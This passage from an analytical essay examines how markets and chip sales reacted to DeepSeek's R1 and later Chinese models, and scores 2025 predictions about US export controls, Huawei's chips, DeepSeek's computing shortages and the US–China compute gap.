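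Taboga compared the market's reaction to R1 with its reaction to Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3 cost customers $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but about seven times R1's. Moonshot made no comparable claim of cheap training.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
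| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indexes fell by almost the same amount after K3 as after R1, but shares in rival Chinese developers fell the most after K3. Taboga concludes that investors treated R1 as news about how much computing AI needs and K3 as news of another competitor. If so, R1's low reported cost lowered Nvidia's share price more than the release of a strong Chinese model did. But these are raw price changes, and the K3 period also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

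When DeepSeek previewed V4 on 24 April 2026, investors hardly reacted. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, said they had come to expect new competitors, which were "baked into valuations", according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald. On the next trading day, stock markets in Taiwan and South Korea, which depend heavily on chipmakers, reached new highs.

### Chip sales after the fall

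The largest buyers of chips did not cut their plans. Meta had said on 24 January 2025 that it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion on capital projects that year, and it kept to that plan after Nvidia's shares fell. In early February, Alphabet announced plans to spend about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. There was also no sign of a glut in rental prices. SemiAnalysis reported on 31 January that H100s had become more expensive in many regions of Amazon's cloud since the release of V3 and R1, though a few weeks of one company's prices is weak evidence.

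Nvidia's sales kept growing. The figures for the two April quarters come from Taboga and the others from NVIDIA's results of November 2026.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| April 2026 | $82 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion |

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the latest quarter, slightly higher than a year earlier, so it did not have to sell the extra chips cheaply. Its customers have strained to pay for them. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital expenditure of five large cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow within months.

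Both terms of the identity, price and use, have changed greatly. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. Weekly use of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026, about 109 times as many. OpenRouter's customers are a small and unusually price-conscious part of the market, so total use probably grew less.

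Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures show that demand rose while AI became more efficient, but not that efficiency caused the rise, as the paradox requires. Over the same period, models also became much more capable and companies began using them as agents for long tasks. Both changes would have required more chips even without the efficiency gains.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You, October 2026) estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Growth had been much faster in 2023, at roughly six times a year, but it slowed before V3 was released. Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing since then, but none were statistically significant. If DeepSeek had greatly raised or lowered demand for chips, the growth rate should have changed after January 2025, and no clear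 change is visible. A change in demand may not show up in sales, however, because chip production is limited. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### Whether the sellers were wrong

*Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) reported that many on Wall Street were calling the fall overdone the day after it happened. The selling could still have been reasonable, even though Nvidia's later revenue seems to prove them right, because a share price reflects what might happen as well as what does. If investors came to see a one-in-three chance that Nvidia's future profits would be half what they had expected, the shares should fall by a sixth, or about 17%, even though there would still be a two-in-three chance that profits would grow as expected.

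Nvidia's price was also very sensitive to small changes in expectations, because the shares had been trading at about 56 times earnings. In the simplest textbook formula, a share is worth its earnings divided by the difference between the return investors require and the permanent growth rate they expect. At 56 times earnings, that difference is about 1.8 percentage points, so lowering the expected growth rate by less than 0.4 points would cut the price by 17%. The formula is too simple for a company growing as fast as Nvidia, but it shows that the shares could fall that far without investors expecting chip sales to collapse.

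DeepSeek published the cost figure in December, about a month before Nvidia's shares fell. That delay is better evidence that investors made a mistake than Nvidia's later sales are. DeepSeek also warned in its report that the figure left out earlier research, so investors who took it for the full cost of building such a model had misread the report.

Another reason sales growth can't settle the question is that investors compare results with what they already expected. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year. Its shares fell about 13%, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), amid leadership changes and an accounting investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

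## What rival readings of the export controls predicted, and what happened

V3 and R1 also set off an argument in Washington about export controls. Some people thought the controls had backfired by making Chinese engineers more efficient. Others thought the controls had barely begun to work, because DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that could still be sold to China through a gap in the first rule. Both sides made predictions that can now be checked against almost two years of events.

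### The predictions of early 2025

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a think-tank commentary published two days after Nvidia's record loss, argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. Companies with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently, whereas DeepSeek's engineers had to find ways to train with less computing. Brookings expected other Chinese companies to do the same. It also expected China to make its own leading-edge chips eventually, and to benefit more from them because it had learned to economise.

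Heim and Huang expected shortages to grow. Chinese developers were still using data centres built before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building sites for hundreds of thousands. They expected the real test to come when the Chinese sites needed upgrading or expanding. They thought single training runs would be affected least, because AI companies typically spend 60–80% of their computing on deployment, which mostly means answering users' requests. They warned that DeepSeek would have trouble with a surge of users. RAND added that a developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, and so makes fewer discoveries.

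Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, expected the export controls to have their largest effects when developers increased their computing another ten, a hundred or a thousand times. He also pointed out that Nvidia couldn't make enough chips for all its customers, so any chip it didn't sell to China went to someone else, usually in the United States.

Dario Amodei gave the clearest dates in a January 2025 essay, where he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected export controls to largely determine whether China would then have it too.

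Liang Wenfeng had already said in a July 2024 interview that chips, not money, held DeepSeek back. According to MR Online, which published an English version, the interview took place shortly after DeepSeek's V2 model had made the company famous in China, so he wasn't making excuses for a failure.

Liang also estimated that Chinese companies need up to four times as much computing power for the same results. He was describing the effect of less efficient methods, so the estimate is weak evidence about the export controls, although CSIS attributes the extra computing to the use of H800s.

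### Whether scarcity made developers efficient

Other Chinese companies followed DeepSeek in designing large models that need little arithmetic for their size. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, describes two such models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion and uses about 48 billion at a time. Meituan also gave it a large store of common token patterns, which moves work from arithmetic to memory and so suits weaker chips.

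Liang supports Brookings' explanation. Discussing American companies and cost-cutting at a 2026 meeting with investors, he said that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability", according to an unofficial transcript (The Low Down, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*).

However, V3's design suggests that the controls contributed little to its efficiency. Working around the H800's slow connections only recovered speed that an H100 would have given DeepSeek, while needing fewer operations helps on any chip. According to CSIS, High-Flyer was obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed, and every leading developer has a financial reason to want it.

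Heim and Huang make the better objection to Brookings's view that scarcity helps innovation. Finding an efficient method takes many experiments, and DeepSeek's parent company had bought 10,000 A100s before the controls began. A company short of chips from the start might never have found the methods. RAND objected that if scarcity drove innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. This goes too far, because scarcity could help somewhat without being the only thing that matters.

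### DeepSeek's shortage of computing

Heim and Huang's warning about a surge of users came true within weeks. After R1's release, DeepSeek had widespread outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought it much more likely that DeepSeek had too little computing power.

DeepSeek's capacity was limited again when it launched V4 in April 2026. In May the company restricted how often free users could resubmit requests and stopped them from uploading files in one mode. The 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese business newspaper, said the limits were mainly aimed at people who ran automated programs through the free service.

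DeepSeek's limits of November 2026 affected ordinary users. TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) dates the first complaints to Sunday 15 November. According to Yicai's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*, some people used up their daily allowance in less than two hours. DeepSeek also cut the maximum message length to about 40,000 characters and closed long conversations after a week of inactivity, or in some cases three days. It had not announced a general policy, but its notices to users cited "insufficient computing power".

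Demand had grown quickly. According to Yicai's longer Chinese report, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, released on 10 September, handled 15.8 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 14 September and 59.2 trillion in the week to 15 November. DeepSeek's status page recorded at least five disruptions from October, including one that lasted five hours.

That growth could have strained DeepSeek's supply. The November figure is about 8.5 trillion tokens a day. Liang said DeepSeek had been allocated 16,000 Huawei chips, and Cunningham estimates that these could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran a small model like V4 Flash. OpenRouter's customers would therefore have needed roughly half to three-quarters of that capacity, before counting DeepSeek's own app and direct customers. But other companies may have served some of OpenRouter's requests, and DeepSeek also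 has Nvidia chips.

A company can run short of chips without export controls, so DeepSeek's usage limits don't prove that the controls are working. OpenAI, which can buy any chip it likes, also restricted use of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 because it had too few chips. DeepSeek's app is free and has no paid plan, so the company can't reduce demand by charging for it. Better evidence for Liang's claim is that DeepSeek was still turning users away in November 2026, although it had raised about $23 billion by October. But most of that money had only just arrived, and new chips take months to install.

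It is much harder to tell whether DeepSeek also lacks chips for experiments. According to minutes of the investor meeting reported in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang attributed every difference between DeepSeek and its American rivals to computing power. But in the transcript published by The Low Down, he said that exploratory research needs very few chips, and that producing enough high-quality labelled data would take time however much money or hardware DeepSeek had. He was also raising money to buy computing power, which gave him a reason to stress its importance.

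### What Huawei's chips can replace

If Chinese companies could train on Chinese chips, American controls would matter much less. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had first tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model.

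This fits what CSIS had heard earlier that year about DeepSeek's tests of the Ascend 910C. DeepSeek reportedly found the chip unattractive for training but got about 60% of an H100's performance when running models on it. The chip compares worse in training because training requires an enormous amount of arithmetic and constant communication across the whole cluster. Running a model depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, where Huawei is less far behind. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascends in serving users and eight to ten in training.

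By April 2026 DeepSeek had adapted V4 to Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for part of the training. Cunningham thinks the chips could have handled much of the post-training, which consists largely of generating and scoring answers, but found no evidence that DeepSeek used them for pre-training. The Blackwell traces in V4's weights suggest that DeepSeek did the pre-training on Nvidia chips.

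Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and Cunningham finds the account technically plausible. By the rule of six, the run took about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, three times as many as V3's. Cunningham estimates that it needed 1.7 million chip-days, whereas V3's pre-training took 111,000. Each of V3's H800s therefore did about five times as much work per day as one of Meituan's chips. Large-scale training on Chinese hardware is possible, but it takes many more chips, and LongCat performs less well than the leading models.

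DeepSeek plans to try training on Huawei chips again. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang told investors he wanted to train more on Chinese chips and expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026. DeepSeek already uses Huawei chips to serve users, and in December 2026 TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported that Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash.

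Opinions differ on how good Huawei's newest systems are. According to Zhang, the minutes describe the Ascend 950 SuperPod, which links thousands of chips, as comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a major AI conference in Shanghai, quotes Chinese specialists who put Huawei's chips about two generations behind. Both could be right, because Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them.

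According to the minutes, production capacity is the main constraint, and Huawei's sales plans support that. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that the company had put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it couldn't make enough for China.

### The size of the compute gap

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026, published by Epoch AI) is the most detailed comparison of individual sites. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much heat they could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips would have been available when each building opened.

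Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older 910B chips in operation, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

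Colossus 2 may be unusual, but national figures also show a large gap. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. At Cottier and Bye's conversion rate, these equal about 690,000 H100s, or three-fifths of the computing power at this one American site.

Huawei is also adding computing power much more slowly than Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output, each with about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. By their estimate, Huawei's chips will provide roughly 25 times less computing power in total. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, partly because export controls keep the best chip-making machines out of China. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory also limits Huawei's production. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei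 smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

These figures leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own or rent. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, includes them. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, in two scenarios for American policy. In the lenient scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the strict one, it stops smuggling and most renting, and revokes the export licences it has granted for the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100.

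| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By 2030, China's own chip production matters about as much as American policy. The gap is fivefold under lenient rules with slow growth in Chinese production, and also under strict rules with fast growth. Rhodium Group thinks US policy will most likely fall between the two.

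The H200 licences could greatly increase China's computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

### The rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by renting chips abroad. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to Rhodium Group, it also adds licence requirements for five countries, mostly in South-East Asia, where the risk of diversion to China is high, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. On 23 November the department put seven South-East Asian companies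 on a trade blacklist.

Moonshot expects to release major models half as often if it loses all its overseas computing. The Business Times reported that Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but a person familiar with the matter said the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The newspaper also reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7% within weeks, to $7.19 an hour, though a small fall over such a short time could have other causes.

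DeepSeek may lose less from the rule than its rivals if it owns all its clusters, as Liang told investors. The rule can't explain DeepSeek's usage limits, which began before the rule took effect.

The rule will be hard to enforce without better records. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, written before the rule, reports that researchers have a fairly good idea of how many chips China makes and buys but don't know how much computing it rents. If cloud providers track this, they don't publish the figures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington should require providers to identify their customers.

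### Why a small lag doesn't show that chips are unimportant

Chinese models have mostly stayed less than a year behind American ones since 2023. Many Chinese developers had restricted chips, so this doesn't show that the controls or chips don't matter. The evidence that they had them includes the Blackwell traces and a June 2026 article saying that large Chinese technology companies were increasingly buying B300s directly. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language reporting, cites the article. The restricted chips are an unmeasured confounding factor, which makes it hard to identify why Chinese models have stayed this close.

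In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the gap between American and Chinese computing doubles from six to 12 times in 2027. If the American total stays about the same, this means that without the strict controls, roughly half of Chinese firms' computing would come from smuggling, renting and H200 licences.

Restricted chips could matter a great deal to a single developer, and DeepSeek's supply is an example. The Blackwell cluster behind V4-Pro was equivalent to about 5,000 H800s. Liang reported a fleet of 20,000 in May 2026, but according to the minutes that Zhang saw, most of that hardware had arrived in the previous two months. DeepSeek would then have had fewer than 10,000 when it trained V4, and the Blackwell cluster would have been at least half of its computing.

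A shortage of chips may also have less effect on the lag than people expect, because AI improves so quickly. By the rough estimate used earlier for Chinese developers, more chips and better methods together increase effective computing about eightfold a year. If total computing determined a model's ability, the lag would be:

lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(8)

A sixfold gap would then mean a lag of about ten months. Halving China's computing power would widen the gap to 12-fold but lengthen the lag only to about 14 months. This estimate is crude because it ignores distillation and assumes that developers on both sides are equally efficient. Still, it shows that chips could matter a great deal even if Chinese models were never more than about a year behind.

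Nobody can observe what China would have achieved without the controls. CSIS thinks it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead of the United States. Brookings' argument implies the opposite, that Chinese developers would have had less reason to become efficient.

The November rule is a partial test, because it changes what Chinese developers can get while leaving their engineers in place. But American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. Both changes have already contributed to Z.ai's delay, and if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the gap is due to each.

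### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Made by | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity will lead Chinese companies to efficient methods | Brookings | Borne out | Designs from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan, though scarcity was not the only cause |
| The controls speed up China's progress overall | Brookings | Undecided | No comparison with a China free of controls |
| China will make leading-edge AI chips | Brookings | Undecided | No date given; Huawei remains about four years behind |
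| DeepSeek will struggle to serve its users | Heim and Huang | Borne out | Outages in 2025, usage limits in 2026 |
| A shortage of chips will hold back experiments | RAND | Undecided | Only Liang's inconsistent account |
| The gap in computing will widen | Heim and Huang, CSIS | Borne out, on limited data | The largest American site grew from 200,000 to over a million H100 equivalents |
| China will fall further behind in capability as clusters grow | CSIS | Contradicted so far | Measured lags did not grow up to mid-2026 |
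| Controls will decide whether China has AI smarter than almost all humans | Amodei | Undecided | The forecast runs to the end of 2027 |
| Chips, not money, limit DeepSeek | Liang | Largely borne out | Usage limits despite about $23 billion in new funding |

The score for capability is the most debatable. Allen made his forecast on the condition that Washington enforced the controls properly, and it did not. Liang also told investors that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, a longer lag than CAISI's figure of eight months for V4 Pro. But if supporters of the controls blame every small lag on poor enforcement, no result could count against their view. A fairer test would be whether the lag grows once the new rule has been in force for about a year and inspectors can show that few restricted chips are getting through.
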